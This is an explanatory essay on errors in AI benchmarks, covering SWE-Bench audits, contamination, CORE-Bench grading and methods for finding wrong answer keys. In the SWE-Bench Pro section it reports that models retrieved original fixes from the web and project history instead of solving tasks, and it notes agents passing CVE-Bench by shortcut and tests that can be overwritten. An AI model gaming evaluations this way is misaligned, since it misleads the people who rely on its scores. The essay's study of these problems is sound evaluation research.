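GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in Verified. Each could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task description for some tasks, so their training data had included at least part of the benchmark. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks this affected, so readers can't tell how much contamination raised the scores.

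Passing a faulty test isn't proof of recall either. A model could guess the name `get_annotation` because it follows the pattern of `get_visibility` in the same file. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) suggests asking models to produce such details from the issue alone, then again with access to the project's code. A model that can name an arbitrary detail without seeing the code probably remembers it, while one that needs the code may have worked the detail out from the project's conventions.

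### The ceiling on Verified

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If no patch could pass them, and all the other tasks were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so models seemed to have almost no room left to improve.

But a model can score near the ceiling while failing dozens of the sound tasks, because passes on faulty tasks make up for those failures. If a model with a score of 80.9% had passed 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, it would have solved only about 374 of the other 418, or 89%. In the audit, the engineers found no serious fault in 56 of the tasks that o3 could not reliably solve.

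Later models went well past 83.6%. Agentpedia, a website that summarizes model releases, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which gives a score of 95.5% in June 2026. Even if Mythos 5 solved all 418 of the other tasks, its pass rate on the faulty ones, *g*, must satisfy:

0.955 = 0.836 + 0.164*g*

This gives a *g* of 73%, or about 60 of the 82 tasks. A model could evidently solve most of these tasks if it could recall, guess or infer what the tests required, although OpenAI had called them "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human".

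### Checking every task

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% fault rate is almost certainly too high for the whole benchmark. Counting only the 82 known faults probably underestimates it, because that treats the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't recheck as sound.

Aggarwal and Hu avoided both problems by having two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examine every task. Each model read the description and the tests, but not the original repair, and judged whether the tests would accept every correct patch that a competent programmer might reasonably write. A task counted as over-strict only if both models judged that the tests would reject some of these patches.

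On 206 tasks whose status was already known, the judges caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. These were fairly clear cases, so the judges may be less accurate on borderline tasks.

The judges flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in Pro (35%). Auditing only the tasks that models fail can greatly overstate how common flagged tasks are. In Verified, the judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions solved, but 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved.

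On average, the 30 submissions solved 88% of the unflagged tasks and 31% of the flagged ones. These figures can replace the unknown pass rates in the ceiling formula:

*S* = 0.766 × 0.88 + 0.234 × 0.31 = 0.75

If the submissions had done as well on the flagged tasks as on the rest, they would have averaged 88% instead of 75%. Flagged tasks also tend to be harder, which explains some of that 13-point difference. The judges flagged 13% of the tasks that engineers expected to take less than 15 minutes and 58% of those they expected to take more than an hour. But at every level of difficulty, the submissions scored more than 50 points lower on flagged tasks than on the rest.

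### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu checked whether the tests had rejected correct patches by loosening the tests and regrading existing patches. They collected 2,186 patches for flagged tasks that had failed the tests for the reported fault but hadn't broken anything else. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests to remove requirements that the task description didn't specify. Each new version still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the original repair and the patches that had passed before.

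With the looser tests, 61% of the failed patches passed. One Django task was to restore the length limit on a login form. The original test required the limit to be stored as the number 255, so it rejected a patch that stored it as the text "255", although both produce the same web page. In a Pylint task, the issue specified a folder for the program's data, but the test required a different one. All 30 submissions failed that test, then passed once it accepted the folder named in the issue.

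Loosening any test will let some wrong patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu had Opus loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had previously failed those tasks, 29% now passed, mostly on five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read a sample of the patches for those five and found that in four, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong too. Counting all of them as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission, or about 7 to 12 percentage points, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper limit. Opus was also one of the two judges, so when it loosens a flagged test, that isn't fully independent evidence that the test was too strict.

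### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after auditing Pro as well.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first picked out 286 tasks as possibly broken, and these then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the project's code, ran tests and studied models' failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

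OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types:

- over-strict tests, which reject working code because of details the task doesn't specify
- underspecified descriptions, which omit requirements that the tests enforce and that a model can't reasonably infer
- lax tests, which let incomplete solutions pass
- misleading descriptions, which contradict the tests

One task with a misleading description asks for code that turns entries in a table of contents into text. The example in the description starts with one space, but the tests require two, so a model that follows the example exactly fails.

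Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher. A filter that looks for suspicious failures is also likely to miss lax tests, because wrong patches pass them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes OpenAI for publishing its totals but not its verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore can't check the verdicts or calculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

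Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, audited Pro without this selection problem. VentureBeat reports that the company chose 30 tasks at random, had ten model setups attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. On DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%.

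If these error rates applied to every patch, a model that truly solved a share *m* of the tasks would expect to score:

0.76*m* + 0.085(1 − *m*)

A model that solved 70% of the tasks would score about 56%, and one that solved all of them would score 76%. But thirty tasks is a small sample, and Datacurve had an interest in finding fault with a competitor.

Newly commissioned tasks can still be ambiguous. DeepSWE's 113 tasks were written from scratch, but *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified descriptions in 29 of them (25.7%). An ambiguity does no harm if the test results don't depend on which reading is chosen. In one task, the description allows two readings, but the official tests only check a setting in which both give the same result.

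### Passing more tasks than were sound

Anthropic's system card gives Claude Mythos 5 a score of 80.3% on Pro, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken and no patch could pass them, the highest possible score would be 70%. Mythos 5 must therefore have passed some of the tasks that OpenAI considers broken, and the minimum number depends on which review is right:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
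|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if every broken task fails | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Fewest broken tasks passed at 80.3% | 56 | 105 |
| Share of the broken tasks | 28% | 42% |

These minimums assume that the model solved every sound task. If it failed any, it must have passed more of the broken ones.

Some solutions pass only because the tests are lax. In one task, the model must build a cache, which stores results for reuse. Dan and colleagues found that the tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

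But there are too few lax tests to explain all the passes. OpenAI's agent-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, or about 30 tasks. If Mythos 5 passed all 30, it still passed at least 26 tasks with other faults. The engineers chose lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. By their count, even if Mythos 5 passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults.

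Recall could explain some of those. Ganhotra quotes OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5, which has a note about "evidence of memorization" beside the Pro score, and a similar footnote from Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.7. But in its February audit, OpenAI found signs of contamination much less often in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word.

Some tasks may also be less broken than the reviewers thought. A test that requires one of several reasonable choices will still pass any model that happens to make that choice. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged a few tasks for having such tests, even though nearly all the leading submissions had solved them.

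### Looking up the repair

A model can also look up the original fix while it works instead of remembering it from training. That fix will pass even the most unreasonable test, because the tests came with it.

For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, one for each public Pro task. The auditor wasn't told which attempts had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Opus had mostly found the fix on the public web, but sometimes it had searched the project's stored history, which still contained the later changes.

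Jain then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again:

| Model | Open setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (highest setting) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus looked up the repair for 63% of the tasks it passed in the open setup, but it could evidently solve about three-quarters of these looked-up tasks without help. It passed about 637 tasks in the open setup, roughly 401 with a retrieved repair and 236 without. In the restricted setup it passed about 534. If it solved the same 236 again, most of the other 298 must have been tasks for which it had previously looked up the repair.

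Dan and colleagues found a similar result. A leading model copied the original repair from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of those tasks (68%).

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Jain's restricted setup, so part of the newer models' apparent progress came from looking up more repairs. The size of the effect also depended on the prompt, since models tried to retrieve repairs more often when Jain told them to keep working without stopping.

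Retrieval was probably a smaller factor in Anthropic's published scores. In the company's system card, Opus 4.8 scored only 69.2% on Pro, below even the 73.0% it scored in Cursor's restricted setup. The 80.3% for Mythos 5 comes from the same system card. The 73.0% is slightly above the 72.6% ceiling from the agent-assisted review, so even with most retrieval blocked, Opus 4.8 must have passed a few supposedly broken tasks in some other way.

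The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models were copying fixes from the projects' histories.

### Repairing the benchmark

In October 2026, Scale AI released a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues had reviewed all 731 tasks with the help of AI agents and 23 software engineers. They repaired 391 tasks, dropped 89 and kept the other 251 without individual changes.

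| Main fault | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description never states | 119 | 22 |
| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The description gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| The marking software or test environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

They changed or dropped 66% of the tasks, but the share that were broken may be lower, because many of the changes to the marking software only limited which tests it ran and may never have affected a score. Missing requirements, contradictions and weak tests were the main fault in 190 tasks, or 26%, close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent-assisted review.

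However, some faults in the marking software did cause it to reject correct work. In one task, any complete solution also had to update a sample configuration file. The hidden tests came with their own changes to that file, and the old software couldn't apply those changes once the model had edited it, so it recorded a failure without checking whether the code worked. Problems of this kind spoiled 44 runs.

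Dan and colleagues repaired a description by adding the missing requirement, without changing the tests. An engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution then wrote code from the new description. The repair counted only if that code passed the hidden tests.

Repairing a task's description works like adding the list of bank holidays to the parcel item. In one task, the model had to write code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If the code couldn't read an application's name, it had to use the name of the application's folder instead. The tests required "Sample", but code that followed the old description returned "Sample.app". Once the description included an instruction to remove ".app", all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which none had done before. Dan and colleagues followed 27 such repairs. Every system had failed 18 of these tasks before the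 repair, and all the leading systems solved 15 of the 18 afterwards. The models had already been able to write the code for those 15, but the old descriptions hadn't specified what the tests required.

With network access blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). The models could still have remembered some repairs from training, since all the repairs were public before the models came out. The new descriptions also specify choices that a programmer on a real project might have to make alone, so a high score is now weaker evidence that a model handles vague instructions well.

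Broken tests matter much less for the earliest results on Pro, when the best models scored 23.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken and no model passed any of them, those models solved 33% of the sound tasks (0.233 ÷ 0.70), so removing the broken tasks would have raised their score by only ten points. The scaffold may have lowered their scores more, since CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in OpenAI's coding scaffold than in one that offered only a command line.

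## CORE-Bench: a score that rose from 42% to 95%

The scaffold mattered even more on CORE-Bench, a benchmark from Princeton University. Switching to a different scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 36 points, and correcting the grading then added 18 more, with no change to the model.

### Reproducing a published result

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can repeat a scientific paper's calculations using the original code and data. This is often hard for people too. In a 2022 challenge, independent researchers tried to reproduce 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data, and fully succeeded with only 18. Attempts can fail because authors didn't record which software versions they used, or because old software won't run on new computers.

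For *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) took 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science from CodeOcean, a website where researchers share code in ready-to-run packages. They checked that each package worked, then wrote questions about its output, such as a trained model's accuracy or the correlation shown in a plot. An agent earns the point for a paper only if it answers every question about it correctly. Each paper has at least one question that an agent can't answer by guessing, such as an open-ended numerical one.

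| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output |
| Medium | The code and a file that sets up the right software automatically | Run the code and find the answers |
| Hard | The code and the authors' written instructions | Install the software, work out the right command, run the code and find the answers |

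Comparing the levels helps show why an agent fails, as the open-book test does for SimpleQA. In 2024, the best agent, which used GPT-4o, scored 60% on Easy and 21% on Hard. It failed on 40% of the papers even when given the code's output, so about half of its failures on Hard probably came from misreading results and the rest from failing to install or run the code.

### Three scores for one model

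The Princeton team runs a leaderboard that tests agents on 45 of the papers at the Hard level. The team built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with it in late 2025. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and told the team that the model did far better. The team confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

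| Scaffold and marking | Papers reproduced | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, original marking | 19 of 45 | 42% |
| Claude Code, original marking | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| Claude Code, corrected marking | 42 of 44 | 95% |

For the last score, the team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks with marking errors and removed one task that had become impossible because its code downloaded a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. In the two tasks that Opus still failed, it couldn't resolve conflicts between software packages or identify the right results.

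The counts don't quite add up, since 35 plus eight is 43. They would if Opus had already passed one of the eight tasks, or had passed the one the team removed.

The team corrected the marking only for the Claude Code run. Some of the 26 failures with CORE-Agent may also have been correct answers, so the 42% was probably too low even for that scaffold.

### A tolerance of zero

Some papers' code gives slightly different results each time it runs. To allow for this, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time. The standard formula for three runs is:

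*x̄* ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3)

Here *x̄* is the average of the three results and *s* is their standard deviation. The interval extends about five standard deviations on each side of the average.

For example, two invented papers might predict which patients will return to hospital. The first paper's code involves some randomness, and its three runs give accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. The standard deviation is 0.01, so answers from about 0.77 to 0.87 pass. The second paper's code has no randomness and gives 0.8273641 every time. Its standard deviation is zero, so only that exact value passes. An agent that rounds to 0.8274 fails, and so does one whose computer produces 0.8273642 because it handles decimals slightly differently.

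The marking was therefore strictest on questions whose answers did not vary between runs, which were all but 17 of the benchmark's 181. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a case in which the marking rejected 96.12 because the correct answer was listed as 96.124991…. One such rejection fails the whole paper, even if every other answer is right.

Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and answers based on valid readings of them were marked wrong. Specifying how many decimal places to report and allowing a small margin for error would have avoided the numerical problem.

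### Why the scaffold helped some models and not others

Claude Code didn't help every model:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |

The older Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by nine points with CORE-Agent but lost by 36 with Claude Code. Adding a fixed number of points could not correct the CORE-Agent scores, because the size and even the direction of the change between scaffolds depended on the model.

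Each score comes from a single run, so the nine-point drop for Opus 4.1, a difference of only four papers, could be chance. The 16-paper gain for Opus 4.5 is too large for that. Higher spending doesn't explain the gain either. According to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, the run with Claude Code cost $87 and the run with CORE-Agent cost $169.

The Princeton team isn't sure what caused the difference. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code. CORE-Agent also gives detailed instructions that helped weaker models and may hold back stronger ones. Rerunning Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without those instructions would test the second explanation.

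The team had assumed that one scaffold would suit all models well enough for a fair comparison. Using the same scaffold removes one difference between tests, but that scaffold can still favour some models, so a CORE-Bench score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

The marking corrections create a similar problem. The leaderboard gives a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, so comparing its 95% with Sonnet 4.5's 62% exaggerates the gap. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, avoided the unfairness of checking only a few models' answers. It had 18,866 different answers marked wrong, too many to read, so it reviewed every one that had appeared at least six times, added the correct ones to the answer key and rescored every system.

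### Why the errors were hard to see at 20%

Strict marking can only reject a correct answer if an agent produces one. Let *m* be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves and *b* the share on which the marking rejects correct work. If the faulty tasks are as hard as the others, the share of recorded failures that are really successes is:

*bm* / (1 − *m* + *bm*)

With eight faulty tasks out of 44, *b* is 18%:

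| Tasks truly solved | Recorded score | Failures that are really successes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 4% |
| 50% | 41% | 15% |
| 95% | 78% | 78% |

When the best agents scored about 20%, a reviewer would have had to read more than 20 failed attempts to expect to find one correct answer marked wrong. For an agent that truly solves 95% of the tasks, most of the recorded failures are marking errors, so checking by hand matters most for the last few unsolved tasks. The Princeton team found automatic marking good enough up to a score of about 80%.

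Stronger agents also expose faults in a benchmark that weaker ones never reach. Opus 4.5 often solved a task by a correct method the designers hadn't expected, and the automatic marking rejected the result.

A task that no model solves is worth rechecking, but it isn't necessarily broken. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually at fault. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) gives some support for this, using a benchmark of questions about pictures. Ten people had answered each question. For 13% of all the questions, at most three of the ten had given the official answer. Among the questions that every model failed, that share was 53%. The official answer to one of these was "dissecting worm", which two people had given, while models gave answers such as "examining specimen".

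*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked statistics exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answer keys. The other questions were truly difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question the model couldn't see.

### Errors that raise scores

Rechecking only the failures can raise a score but not lower it. Suppose three of Opus 4.5's passes were undeserved. A full review would give it 39 of 44 papers, or 89%, while a review of its failures alone would still give it 95%. The Princeton team checked the errors Carlini had reported, which matters because Carlini works for the company that makes the model. But the team described no similar review of the tasks Opus had passed.

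An agent is unlikely to pass a CORE-Bench task by luck, because every answer must be right, but it could pass without running the code if it found the numbers in the published paper. The benchmark's developers have since discussed such shortcuts in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which argues that researchers who retire a benchmark once scores approach 100% miss the chance to study shortcuts, reliability and how well agents handle different kinds of tasks.

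A fair audit checks the questions that models passed as well as those they failed. When Nananukul and Kejriwal checked the answer keys of medical questions, they mixed 60 randomly chosen questions that all 12 models had answered correctly with 552 that some models had missed. The AI auditor saw each question and its key but not which group it came from. A second reviewer then tried to defend every key that the auditor had questioned. The reviewer upheld 125 of the auditor's 136 objections, and none of those 125 involved the 60 questions that every model had passed. Because that sample was small, up to about 5% of such questions could still have faulty keys.

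Errors that raise scores are common in benchmarks for AI agents. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a way to test whether only an agent with the intended ability can complete each task, and whether the marking correctly separates success from failure. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had faults in their tasks and seven had faults in their marking.

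| Benchmark | Fault | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | Score too high by 38 points |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | Too high by about 31 points |
| WebArena (using websites) | The marking ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | Too high by 1.4 to 5.2 points |
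| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | An agent can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without solving anything |
| OSWorld (using a computer), Chrome section | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | Too low by 28 points |

In τ-bench, some customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should recognize this and refuse, but grading only checks that the booking records stay the same, so an agent that returns an empty answer also passes. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, ahead of a GPT-4o agent with 35%.

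The 38-point error applies to an agent that does nothing. A real agent's score is too high only by the share of tasks it passes without understanding the rules. Publishing the do-nothing score beside the others would show readers how many points an agent can get by doing nothing.

The marking for OSWorld's Chrome section checks for particular elements in a web page's code. When a website changes its layout, this check may fail even if the agent has done the right thing. Such changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks, or 28%, so a 28-point underestimate means the agent would have passed every broken task. For other agents, it's safer to treat 28 points as an upper limit.

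Zhu and colleagues also found a false pass by looking into a suspiciously high success rate. In CVE-Bench, agents must attack vulnerable websites, and one possible attack makes the website contact a forbidden server. Agents kept passing this test because they could contact the server themselves, without attacking the website. Success rates fell by 10 points once Zhu and colleagues blocked this.

Even without false passes, 95% on CORE-Bench doesn't mean Opus 4.5 can reproduce 95% of published research, because Siegel and colleagues chose papers whose code was known to work, ran in under 45 minutes and needed a fairly simple command. The questions also cover only some of each paper's results. The team had kept a private set of other papers to use once scores passed 80%, and announced that it would start using them.

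### Items that strong models fail more often

Reading transcripts takes time, so researchers have looked for faulty items in the pattern of scores. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summing up a model with its average score. This makes sense only if all the items measure one ability. In that case, a model's chance of passing any item rises with its ability, and models that pass one item should tend to pass the others. For items *j* and *k*:

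Cov(*Xⱼ*, *Xₖ*) = Cov(*pⱼ*, *pₖ*) ≥ 0

*X* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and *p* is the chance of passing. Covariance (Cov) is positive when two quantities tend to rise together across models. An item deserves a check if models that do better on the rest of the benchmark tend to do worse on it.

A wrong answer key can produce this pattern. If the parcel item's key wrongly listed 16 April, strong models would give the correct date and be marked wrong, while some weaker models would make the same mistake as the key's author and pass.

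Ambiguous wording can do the same. One item in a safety benchmark uses Australian slang to ask for a negative stereotype of a South Asian woman, calling her a "bird". Models that took the word literally wrote harmless stories about birds and scored better than models that understood the request.

Truong and colleagues had reviewers check the 50 items with the most suspicious correlations in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults.

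That rate should be compared with the rate from random checking. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reviewers found that about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, mostly because of the marking. For example, the software accepted "$7" as the price of some ice creams but rejected "$7.00". Random checks would therefore also have found many faults. OpenAI's o1 model reviewed the same 100 questions before the human reviewers did, and 98% of the questions it flagged were invalid.

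Such faults can change rankings as well as scores. An earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from the third-lowest score to the second-highest.

The correlation method has important limits. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations, but few difficult benchmarks have results from that many. A sound item can also look suspicious because it tests a different ability from the rest. And the method can't help with items that every model fails, because researchers can't calculate a correlation when the results don't vary. Wrong rejections are often concentrated in those items.

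### When every model disagrees with the key

Comparing the models' answers can help with those items. If many models fail a multiple-choice question by choosing the same option, the answer key may be wrong.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this on MMLU in December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the answer key.

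| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Key wrong, models right | 61 |
| Key wrong, models also wrong | 2 |
| Unresolved | 6 |

One question is what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone in the US buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right, because the purchase raises consumer spending and imports by the same amount, and GDP includes consumer spending but subtracts imports.

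*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a checked version of part of the benchmark. Experts had already corrected 34 of the 63 wrong keys in MMLU-Redux, and Yue and Vance found the other 29.

At least 91% of the disputed keys were therefore wrong, but the method missed most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 of the keys in the study, and all 12 models' answers differed from the faulty key in only 34 of those cases (40%). If even one model gives the faulty answer, perhaps because it learned the key from its training data, the method misses the error.

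Correcting the 61 keys would raise each model's score by only about 1.1 points. That difference matters when comparing models that score near 100%, but it couldn't explain a low score.

### When models are wrong together

Agreement is strong evidence only if models rarely make the same mistake. Let *e* be the share of wrong keys, *a* the chance that all the models agree against a wrong key, and *c* the chance that they all agree against a correct one. The share of disputed keys that are really wrong is:

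*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*c*)

Suppose 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and the models unanimously disagree with 40% of those wrong keys. On an easy benchmark, the models might all make the same mistake on only 0.1% of the correctly keyed questions, so 93% of the keys they unanimously dispute would be wrong. On a hard benchmark where they shared a mistake on 5% of the correctly keyed questions, only 20% of the disputed keys would be wrong. Yue and Vance's success on MMLU, which is easy for current models, is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on Humanity's Last Exam.

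*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) shows how much difficulty matters. When eight AI-generated answers to a medical question all agreed, the shared answer differed from the answer key on 13% of questions in MedQA but on 79% in the much harder MedXpertQA. Some of those keys may be wrong, but an extraordinary number would have to be wrong to explain the 79%.

Models from different companies make many of the same errors, so using a mix of them helps less than it might seem. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models both got a question about a picture wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, versus 26% to 27% expected by chance.

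*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates how much independent evidence a group of models provides. If *n* models' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they count as roughly this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For six leading models that judged which of two responses was better, *r* was 0.44, so they counted as fewer than two independent models. Adding five open-weight models raised the total to nearly four, because the two groups made different mistakes. If *r* were also 0.44 for Yue and Vance's 12 models, they would count as about two.

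Models can also agree because they share a habit. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives an example in which four models all gave the energy of a chemical reaction as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave it as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The models were wrong if the question asked for the value per gram, but the question was at fault if it didn't specify a unit. The four models unanimously disagreed with the key on six problems. In two, their answer was correct but in a different format, and the other four were real mistakes.

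A second test can help decide which disputed answer keys to check first. *Unanimously Wrong* describes asking the question again with evidence against the agreed answer. Across three benchmarks, the majority changed its answer in 14% to 27% of cases where it had been wrong and 3% to 6% where it had been right. Most wrong majorities kept their answer, so disputed keys still need a blind check by experts.
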